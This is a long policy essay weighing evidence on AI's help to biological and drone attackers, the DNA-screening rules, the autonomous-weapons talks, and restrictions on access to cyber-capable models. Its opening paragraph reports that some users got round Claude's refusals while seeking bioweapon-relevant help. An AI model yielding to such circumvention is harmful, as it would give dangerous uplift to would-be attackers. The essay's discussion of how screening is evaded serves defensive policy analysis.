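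Reports of misuse also leave the size of the gain unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. One group was planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals, much as the Dutch and American teams had done in 2011. Some users got round the restrictions after Claude refused their requests. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and Digi24 does not report that anyone in the five cases was building a weapon. The cases show that trained people want this kind of help, but Hong and colleagues' trial did not measure how much such people would gain from it.

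### Whether skill and materials still stop attackers

Sceptics think the remaining obstacles are physical. Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Singaporean account of Australian reporting, cites experts who say that an attacker would still need some professional skill, plus equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. One of them, Brendan Walker-Munro of Southern Cross University, says that having a recipe is different from being able to cook. The sceptics' best historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientists but never made a working biological weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project or obtained biological materials on its own.

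In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) write on behalf of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a weak defence for society to rely on.

The trial supports each side on different tasks. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. Yet very few people in either group finished the whole sequence, even though they were working in a laboratory that somebody else had paid for and stocked. So Jia and colleagues are right that some hands-on skills are easier to pick up than people assume, but they have not shown that a beginner can combine enough of them.

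The skill barrier also never applied to people who already have the training. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Against someone like that, or a beginner who can learn the necessary skills from an AI model, a society has to rely on controlling materials or on being able to survive the attack.

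### Why defence is slow

COVID-19 shows how long a biological defence can take even when there is worldwide demand for it. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, thanks to years of earlier work on related viruses. Testing and manufacturing took until December, when regulators authorised the first vaccines. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI is best placed to speed up design, which was already the fastest step. It could shorten a trial by picking better candidates, but volunteers' immune responses would still take weeks to develop.

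The disease keeps spreading in the meantime. If cases double every five days, an outbreak grows 64-fold in a month. Early detection is therefore valuable, but doctors usually notice a new disease only once people are ill, and the first patients may appear to have flu. Testing waste water could find some outbreaks earlier, but somebody has to pay for it every year, including years with no outbreak.

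Unlike a vaccine, a good respirator can protect against an airborne germ that nobody has identified, so governments can buy respirators before they know what the threat is. But they seldom buy enough. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks needed for a severe pandemic. A mask also protects people only while they wear it, unlike a software patch, which keeps working once installed.

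For contagious diseases without a vaccine, the experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 is better evidence that attackers have the advantage than the single study the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on. It is weaker evidence about toxins and diseases that don't spread between people, because these harm only the people exposed and doctors can treat some of them with existing drugs. The claim that biology favours attackers is therefore too broad, in the same way as the claim that AI does.

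AI companies and governments are trying to shorten the delay. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. The lab is meant in part to speed up work on vaccines and medicines. Gigi Gronvall, a scientist at Johns Hopkins University, also wants more money for hospital preparedness, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

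### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it to order. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the years after 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from scratch and private groups began to write screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

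Design tools make this method less reliable, because they can produce a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available tools to redesign proteins of concern, entirely on a computer, and ran the results through suppliers' screening software, which missed thousands of variants (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). The team then worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to improve the software, as *The Paraphrase Project* describes. In a second test, the improved tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

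Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked, since the team never made them. An attacker would not know either, and would have to test them. Placing repeated orders is also risky for the attacker. If each order independently has a 3 per cent chance of escaping notice, a buyer who places ten has about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one through, but is almost certain to set off at least one alarm. Whether that deters anyone depends on how the supplier responds.

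The suppliers' update to their programs is the closest thing in biology to a software patch, because it protects everybody without hospitals or households having to do anything. But it blocks only one route to a weapon, and it doesn't protect people once a disease is spreading.

Until recently American suppliers could decide for themselves whether to screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for a legal requirement (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has the list of signatories). On 5 November the White House issued a policy that goes part of the way. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

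- researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers;
- suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years;
- new benchtop machines must refuse a job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use;
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening programs by trying to fool them.

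Breaking the rules can cost a laboratory its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Like the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, the screening requirements apply only to federally funded work, so a private laboratory or an individual may still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Screening has an advantage over the research ban because a supplier with many federally funded customers may find it simplest to check everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad, where suppliers might screen to keep selling to Americans. Two bills in Congress, which NTI wants lawmakers to combine, could extend the requirements to the whole American market.

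Biosecurity experts welcome the policy but have found other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes several of them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about buyers who split their orders among several suppliers, so that no supplier sees all of them. Gronvall points out that the rules leave older benchtop machines unchanged, and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part.

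Partial screening of DNA orders can still stop many dangerous purchases. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, at least 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would stop most buyers who chose a supplier at random, but not one who knew which companies were careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public reports to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak. Another target is for legitimate customers to still get DNA cheaply and easily, which is realistic because the check is mostly automatic and few orders resemble anything dangerous.

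Other physical controls are weaker. American border agents can seize suspicious biological samples but have no standard procedure for identifying them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

### Restricting data and models

Limits on chips and data centres would do little to restrict biological design tools. The Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model trained on detailed enough biological data can design viruses or toxins. University groups can afford to train such models, and they often publish them.

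The data may be a better point of control. Some of the most useful data, which links specific genetic changes to how a virus behaves, comes from slow, expensive experiments in a limited number of laboratories. A government or funder could require those laboratories to share new results of this kind only with vetted researchers, and leave other biological data open. Some developers already limit their training data. Evo 2's training data, for example, excludes viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

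A data rule can only cover results that are not yet public, because public results have already been widely copied. Leaving data out of a published model gives limited protection, since anyone who has the data can train the model on it. The rule would also hide data that vaccine designers want. It would therefore need to define the restricted data narrowly and give researchers quick access, or it would repeat the mistake of the first controls on intrusion software.

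OpenAI vets organisations before giving them access to GPT-Rosalind, which *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes as a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI offered it to approved American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. An organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription is not enough. Anthropic does something similar by offering a single model in two versions. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards.

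GPT-Rosalind is capable enough for the restriction to matter. On one test of predicting what RNA sequences do, the best of its ten attempts beat 95 per cent of past scores by human experts. Its biggest improvement over GPT-5.4 was in planning how to assemble DNA, which is close to the work where older models misled the beginners in the laboratory trial.

Checking organisations is a sensible way to keep out beginners and lone extremists, who rarely belong to one with a compliance department. It is weaker against insiders, as the anthrax letters show, so the developer also has to monitor approved users. It cannot stop someone who uses an open-weight model on a private computer. According to Zaobao, David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, also says that harmful and ordinary research often use very similar methods of analysis, so over-strict limits could hold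 up useful work. A small university laboratory in a poor country may find OpenAI's conditions harder to meet than Moderna does, even though the laboratory may be the first to see a new disease.

### Why the verdict differs from that for cyber attack

The table applies the four premises to software flaws and to the two kinds of biological help.

| | AI that finds software flaws | Chat models helping novices in biology | AI helping experts in biology |
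|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Great harm by a few | Good evidence against weakly defended organisations | Possible; one trial with mid-2025 models found a modest, uncertain gain | Plausible; evidence mostly from developers |
| 2. Defenders cannot match it in time | True for days to years, depending on the victim | True for contagious diseases without a vaccine; less so for treatable ones | Probably true for longer, since a novel agent would have no ready treatment |
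| 3. A restriction would hold | For months, until open-weight models catch up | For months on models; longer on materials | Poorly on published tools; better on materials and new data |
| 4. The cost is worth it | Doubtful if it keeps the tool from many defenders | Likely for narrow limits, since few people need the blocked answers | Depends on quick access for vaccine and drug researchers |

A regulator can wait for better evidence more safely in computer security than in biology. The evidence that AI helps cyber attackers is strong, but many victims can protect themselves within weeks, and thousands of small attacks would give warning of a large one. AI's benefit to biological attackers is uncertain, but almost everybody would be defenceless against a new contagious disease at the same time, and the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

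That is a reason to act on weaker evidence in biology, but only where the measure places little burden on legitimate users. DNA screening burdens honest buyers very little, and it would be worth having whether the uplift per task is 0.74 or 2.62. It also works against someone with an open-weight model, who may still have to buy DNA. Blocking a narrow set of dangerous answers in chat models, with vetted access for scientists, is reasonable too, because far fewer people need those answers than need to find flaws in their own software. Withholding an entire general model over biology is much harder to justify on present evidence, since it would deny everyone the model to block a few kinds of request.

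These measures are aimed at individuals and small groups. A policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) accepts that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but argues that a state programme can mostly get round such limits and that other governments have to deter it. A government with its own laboratories can make its own DNA, so a regulator who wants to restrict a model because a hostile state might misuse it needs a different argument from the one for screening.

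## Autonomous weapons and cheap drones

An army needs about ten thousand soldiers to fire ten thousand rifles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that weapons which select their own targets would remove this limit. He calls them scalable weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to aim or steer them, so a few people could launch as many as they could buy.

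In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, would become cheap to mass-produce and would sooner or later reach the black market. Two years later Russell and FLI made the argument in a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones, each carrying three grams of explosive, recognise their victims and kill them in large numbers.

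This is a claim about asymmetric impact, the amount of harm each attacker can do. If it is right, the damage from an attack is roughly

D = number of weapons × share that hit someone × deaths per hit

and the number of attackers no longer matters.

Most drones in today's wars do not fit Russell's description. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. The Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, usually flies to coordinates entered before take-off. Because Shaheds need no pilots, a small crew can already launch many of them at fixed targets such as power stations. Autonomy would also let them find moving targets, including people.

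### What the argument assumes

Russell's argument depends on supply, reliability and the lack of a cheap defence.

Drones are easier to obtain than the explosives they carry. At 500 dollars each, ten thousand drones would cost 5 million dollars. The small drones that pilots fly in Ukraine often carry a kilogram or more of explosive, so ten thousand would need about ten tonnes, which is hard to buy or make unnoticed. The film's three-gram charges would need only 30 kilograms. If preparing each weapon also takes five minutes, five people would need three weeks of eight-hour days to prepare ten thousand.

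Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how much of the work in a drone attack happens before launch. Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in lorries, which carried them to within a few miles of the bases. President Zelensky said that the operation took about 18 months to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. Autonomy could have replaced most of the pilots, but it could not have shortened the preparation by much.

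An army needs weapons that can reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. A terrorist who wants to kill anyone in a crowd needs much less reliability, so software that no responsible army would accept might be good enough for such an attack. However, ten thousand drones running the same program share its weaknesses, so one trick that fools the program may stop them all.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre disputed the film's premises when it came out. He argued that governments keep military weapons away from terrorists fairly well, that terrorists could not coordinate an attack on that scale, and that defences exist, some as simple as netting. Both sides in Ukraine have since hung nets over roads near the front. They also jam the radio link between pilot and drone, which is often cheaper than shooting the drone down. Jamming that link does not stop a drone that can operate without it, so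 autonomy weakens one of the best cheap defences. Nets still work against autonomous drones, but no city could put them over every street.

### What drones and interceptors cost

The table gives approximate published prices and estimates from 2025 and early 2026.

| Weapon | Use | Cost each, US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Small piloted drone | Attack at short range | 400–1,000 |
| Gerbera | Russian decoy | About 10,000 |
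| Shahed-136 or Russian-built Geran-2 | One-way attack over 1,000 km or more | 20,000–70,000 |
| LUCAS | American one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed | About 35,000 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Defence | 1,000–5,000 |
| Merops interceptor drone | Defence | About 15,000 |
| APKWS guided rocket | Defence | 25,000–35,000 |
| Coyote interceptor | Defence | 100,000 or more |
| AIM-9X missile, fired by a fighter jet | Defence | 400,000–500,000 |
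| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | Defence | About 4 million |

Cost estimates for the Shahed drone vary widely because outsiders are estimating a secret factory's costs, which have changed over time. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that each drone cost Russia about 200,000 dollars in 2022 and 70,000 in 2025, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, used 35,000 in a 2025 analysis. Interceptor prices exclude the radars, launchers and crews needed to use them.

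Defence looks hopeless in the worst price comparison, where a Patriot missile costs more than a hundred times as much as a 35,000-dollar drone. NATO faced a milder version of the problem in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Fighter jets shot down a few with expensive missiles, and many of the drones that entered turned out to be cheap decoys.

### Why the price ratio does not settle the balance

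A defender should compare the price of a missile with the damage it would prevent. Suppose a drone has an even chance of doing 40 million dollars' worth of damage to a power station, and a 4-million-dollar missile would stop it nine times in ten. Firing the missile prevents 18 million dollars' worth of damage on average, so it is worth the money whatever the drone cost.

However, defenders may run out of missiles before money. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of these Patriot missiles in 2025, for all its customers. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones that year, by Ukrainian counts that include decoys. Each Patriot missile Ukraine fires at a drone also leaves one fewer to use against ballistic missiles, which hardly anything else can stop.

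The attacker's cost for each drone that gets through depends on the share that defenders stop. If each drone costs 35,000 dollars and defenders stop 85 per cent, that cost is about 233,000 dollars. If they stop 95 per cent, it rises to 700,000. On a night with 800 drones, about as many as Russia launched in its largest attack of September 2025, this improvement would cut the number getting through from 120 to 40. Ukraine's government has often reported stopping 80 to 90 per cent, including drones that it jammed, and the United Arab Emirates claimed more than 90 per cent against several hundred Iranian drones in early March 2026, though both governments have a reason to overstate their success.

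Cheap interceptors can reverse the cost ratio. If a 3,000-dollar interceptor drone hits one target in three, destroying a Shahed costs 9,000 dollars on average, about a quarter of the Shahed's price. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that full coverage was more plausible against drone swarms than against missiles, and Ukraine's interceptors are some evidence for that. Russia has responded with jet-powered drones that many of the interceptors cannot catch.

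Ukraine first faced Shahed drones in September 2022 but only began using interceptor drones in large numbers in 2025, a lag of nearly three years in a country with skilled engineers and an urgent need for defences. Civilian defenders are further behind. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours in September 2025, and police who see a hostile drone over a football crowd may have nothing they can safely fire at it. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for crowds in peacetime than for a power station in a country at war.

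### What armed groups have done

States have used far more drones than anyone else, but armed groups have used them for a decade. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. An Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a one-way attack drone in January 2024. That July the Houthis, who control much of Yemen and get weapons from Iran, killed a man in Tel Aviv with a long-range drone. In August 2025 Colombian authorities blamed a guerrilla faction for a drone attack on a police helicopter, in which 13 officers died.

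The groups that could strike from farthest away had a state supplier, while groups without one have mostly fitted small explosive charges to commercial drones. Regulators therefore face two different problems. Pressure on Iran might limit the weapons it supplies to the Houthis, but it would not stop a group from buying a drone in a shop in Bogotá.

These attacks show that some groups want to use drones, but not yet that a few people can kill thousands with them, since the death tolls are closer to those of ordinary bombs and guns. The best-known possible use of an autonomous weapon was in Libya in 2020. UN investigators reported that forces allied with the recognised government had used the Kargu-2, a drone that can attack without a data link, against retreating fighters. The investigators did not establish that it had killed anyone without an operator's decision. As Anews notes, public information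 often leaves it unclear how much humans were involved.

### Missile rules and small drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, is an informal arrangement in which 35 governments coordinate exports of missiles and drones. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over drones that can fly that far with smaller payloads.

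The founders chose 500 kilograms because their concern was nuclear weapons, and a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much. The regime later added chemical and biological weapons, and under its guidelines members should now consider whether exports might reach terrorists. But the threshold is still based on the harm a single vehicle can do. A Shahed typically carries about 50 kilograms, so it falls under the looser rules, even though a hundred of them can carry five tonnes. The small drones used at the front line fly too short a distance to meet the threshold for either set of rules. The regime also doesn't bind Iran or China, which are not members.

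The United States has been relaxing how it applies the rules to large drones. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat those that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft. Supporters argued that American refusals had mainly sent buyers to China, which is the usual foreign-availability objection to export controls. The change concerns sales to governments and has little bearing on whether a small group can build a swarm.

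### The UN talks

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members, now 128 states, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a rule.

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a group of governmental experts, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It would prohibit the use of any that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

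The experts agreed a final, non-binding version in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened it by removing references to ethics, reliability and weapon design, and by narrowing its scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which protects people in war.

A review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Under a compromise reached on 21 November, the expert group has two more years to write an agreement and will recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The mandate uses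 the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

Negotiators on both sides argue mostly about humanitarian law and human control. Supporters of new rules say existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, not machines (The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Russia replied in September that existing law is enough and that these weapons can reduce harm to civilians, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

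Asymmetry comes up only as a secondary point. The Red Cross cites possible criminal and terrorist use as a further reason for caution (ICRC 2026). The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups could get the weapons. Armenia regretted that the experts' text did not address the danger of weapons being diverted after sale, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The 2025 draft suggests limiting how many attacks a weapon can make by itself. The stated purpose is to help commanders control the effects, although the limit also sounds like a response to Russell's worry.

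The two justifications can support opposite conclusions about the same weapon, because humanitarian law counts against weapons that often hit the wrong person, while Russell's argument applies most strongly to weapons that work. A drone that reliably finds and kills only its intended targets might comply with the draft, yet it would be ideal for an assassin. A treaty on humanitarian grounds could still help if it led states to make fewer such weapons, since fewer could then be stolen or resold. Under the 2025 draft, states were not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In September, however, the chair dropped a paragraph that covered manufacturing, because some members objected to "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

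### Ordinary parts and the needs of defenders

Opponents of restriction can point out that a small attack drone is made of motors, batteries, a camera and a cheap computer, much like a drone for filming weddings. Investigators have found ordinary commercial electronics, many of them American, inside Iranian drones despite years of sanctions. The software is also hard to control, because programs that recognise people and vehicles are freely available. So premise 3 is weak for the drone itself, though explosives and detonators are harder to get and governments already restrict them.

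Armed forces also need autonomy for defence. If an interceptor can home in on a Shahed by itself, its pilot doesn't have to steer it through the very difficult last few seconds, and it keeps working if the enemy jams its link. A ban on all weapons that select and attack targets without an operator could prohibit the cheap interceptors that have done most to improve Ukraine's position. Governments under threat may also abandon rules they once accepted, as several European countries did when they left the treaty banning landmines because of the threat from Russia.

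This is a good argument against a broad ban but a weaker one against a narrow ban. Ukraine, which depends on drones as much as any country, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross would also prohibit unpredictable ones, and Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit those that humans cannot meaningfully control. Both would restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them, so a predictable, well-controlled interceptor that attacks other drones could still be allowed.

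The distinction between targeting people and targeting drones is hard to enforce, because someone could turn an interceptor into an anti-personnel weapon by changing its software. Governments could make this conversion harder by requiring manufacturers to keep the firing circuit of a piloted drone physically separate from its onboard computer. An inspector could check the separation, and an arms company that wants government contracts would probably comply. A group building drones from hobby parts would ignore the requirement, so police trying to stop such a group would do better to watch for people buying explosives.

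## Choosing, justifying and ending a restriction on AI models

A regulator who accepts all four premises must still choose a form of restriction. An AI company could withhold a model from everyone, offer it only to vetted users or delay its release by a month, and some of these options hinder defenders far more than others. The regulator should also give reasons that other people can check, and say what would end the restriction. In 2026 AI companies and governments made several such decisions, mostly about models that can find and exploit software flaws.

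### Three levels of access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, wrote *Asymmetry by Design* to help AI companies decide who should have access to a model with strong cyber skills. The paper describes three levels of differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others.

| Level | Who gets the capability | When it fits | Main weakness |
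|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | The capability adds little risk | Nobody checks the users |
| Manage access | Vetted users, often in tiers | The capability is useful to defenders but costly if misused | Vetting is slow and complicated |
| Deny by default | A few chosen defenders | The capability could give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a state | Most defenders go without |

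Under managed access, operating system makers might get a model with almost no safeguards. Independent security researchers might get a version that writes an exploit to prove a flaw is real but refuses to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version.

IAPS wants some defenders to have access even at the strictest level of restriction. Otherwise defenders would be unprepared if a foreign intelligence service built a similar model or thieves stole one. The few with access can also protect others. For example, a government could use the model to test the defences of hospitals that don't have access to it.

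To choose a level, a company first measures the model's cyber skills on a seven-step scale, from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's rating is its best result in any area, so a model that is only an apprentice at avoiding detection but matches a state's hackers at finding flaws counts as state-level. The company should also allow for software that customers could build around the model, which can make it much more capable. It then considers how well each group of defenders could use and protect the model, and how many other people depend on that group.

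This method is practical, but it uses a model's skill as a proxy for its danger. A model that finds flaws in web browsers as well as a human expert does would get the same score as one that is equally good at finding flaws in water pump controllers. But browser makers can send out a repair within days, while many pumps will never get one, so the second model needs tighter limits.

The score also leaves out marginal risk. If a free open-weight model is just as capable, withholding the closed one mostly inconveniences defenders. IAPS allows for this by suggesting that companies may prefer to promote access once open models have caught up.

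### Vetted access run by developers

Project Glasswing began close to "deny by default". It grew from about 50 organisations to 150 by June, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic favoured organisations with widely used software, so that each repair would protect many people. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is closer to managed access, because it gives approved defenders looser cyber safeguards than the public gets.

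Anthropic held Mythos back because strong enough safeguards did not exist, which implies that the restriction should end once they do. Anthropic has since offered models such as Fable 5.1 for general use, with safeguards that block some cyber tasks. A company can judge its own safeguards better than outsiders can. But this condition does not depend on whether defenders have repaired their systems, so Anthropic could meet it while most hospitals were still exposed.

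Small hospitals, schools and water companies are the defenders most likely to miss out on access. They seldom write software that others use, and may lack the staff to use a powerful model or keep it secure. IAPS would reach them through the software suppliers and IT companies that serve them. That works only if those companies act on what they learn, and ENISA's survey found that many IT companies are slow to install critical patches. A developer could give them access on the condition that they install such patches within, say, two weeks.

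Foreign defenders also have trouble getting access. Even ENISA had to negotiate with OpenAI for months, so a hospital in Kenya would probably wait longer. A security start-up may have to apply to an AI company that sells competing products. Rejected applicants have no regulator to appeal to.

Developers can act faster than governments. A company that finds a dangerous skill during testing can withhold the model the same day, without waiting for a law. It is reasonable to rely on developers' judgment for the first few weeks of a restriction, but the case for outside review grows stronger the longer the restriction lasts.

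### American review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to let the government examine their most powerful models early. The law firm Cooley summarises the steps in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. Officials develop a classified test of cyber skills and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other agencies and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use.

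Everything except the label is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models. It deals only with cybersecurity, so it would not cover a model just because the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Accounts of the 30 days differ. Cooley and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) place them before the trusted partners get the model. Breaking Defense describes a period when the government and the partners both have the model but the public does not. If the first account is right, the 30 days give companies and hospitals no time to make repairs, and they benefit only if the developer then waits before releasing the model to everyone else.

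An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. If he is right, the order won't delay attackers' access to each model, so any benefit must come from the head start it gives defenders. A month is long enough for a developer to fix a serious flaw in its own product, but not for the IT companies in ENISA's survey to install the fix.

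The order also directs officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for defenders that private schemes overlook, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury is to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs, the stage where Project Glasswing's findings piled up. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. It adds that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short.

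Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects to labelling a company as a developer of a covered model. He argues that a company can refuse to hand over its model, but it cannot refuse the label or see and contest the test that led to it. Officials tell developers the result only "as appropriate". Customers and investors could treat the label as a warning even though it has no legal consequences.

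### A framework the public cannot read

Officials completed the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The White House planned to brief companies on it, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to join. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that OpenAI said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

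Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. Allen (2026) writes for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the White House and its agencies now decide whose models reach the market and who may use them, with no check by Congress. The White House replied that parts of the process need to stay secret for national security, and that it might not publish even the unclassified parts (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

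The government then refused to release the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the refusal, dated 30 October, covered all 60 pages the government had found, including the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government claimed that no part of any document was fit for release. The framework was still secret in early November.

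Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published list of trusted partners would tell hackers whom to break into, and a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to do badly on it. Neither reason justifies withholding the time limits, the legal authority or the procedure for a company that disagrees with a decision. Officials could publish the seven pages with the sensitive thresholds blacked out.

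According to the government's description of the withheld messages, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. If those lists are the main source, a water company that cannot afford the developer's products is unlikely to get early access, however badly it needs protection.

The order lets a company decline to take part, so Allen's claim that the government chooses who can release a model goes further than the order does. But a company might not feel free to decline, given what happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

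### The export letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it, on national security grounds, to stop foreign citizens from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Báo Quảng Ninh, *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese news report). The Congressional Research Service describes one of the models as "showing advanced cyber capabilities". After the letter, the models went offline worldwide, for Americans as well as foreigners. The department withdrew the letter on 30 June.

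A nationality rule is a poor way to keep a model from lone attackers. An American criminal could still use Mythos 5, while a British hospital could not. The rule is also hard to apply online, because a company cannot tell a customer's citizenship from a login, and one account may serve an office with staff from several countries. A company that has to comply at once may have no practical option but to switch the model off for everyone.

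The objection on behalf of defenders is that for 18 days, nobody outside Anthropic could use the two models to find and fix flaws, while attackers could still use open-weight models. In a similar period, customers of a different Anthropic product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a less capable model. Such customers may have been able to keep working with other models in June, so the shutdown could have delayed far fewer repairs than that. But a hospital that had planned its repairs around Mythos 5 would have had no warning of the shutdown.

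The strongest argument for such a letter is speed. If officials discover on the day of release that a model can break into power stations, they cannot spend a month collecting public comments. Governments need some emergency power, but it should be hard to prolong. Companies have little chance of overturning an export decision in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies. An emergency order could instead expire after 14 days unless the department publishes its reasons and shows how defenders will keep their access.

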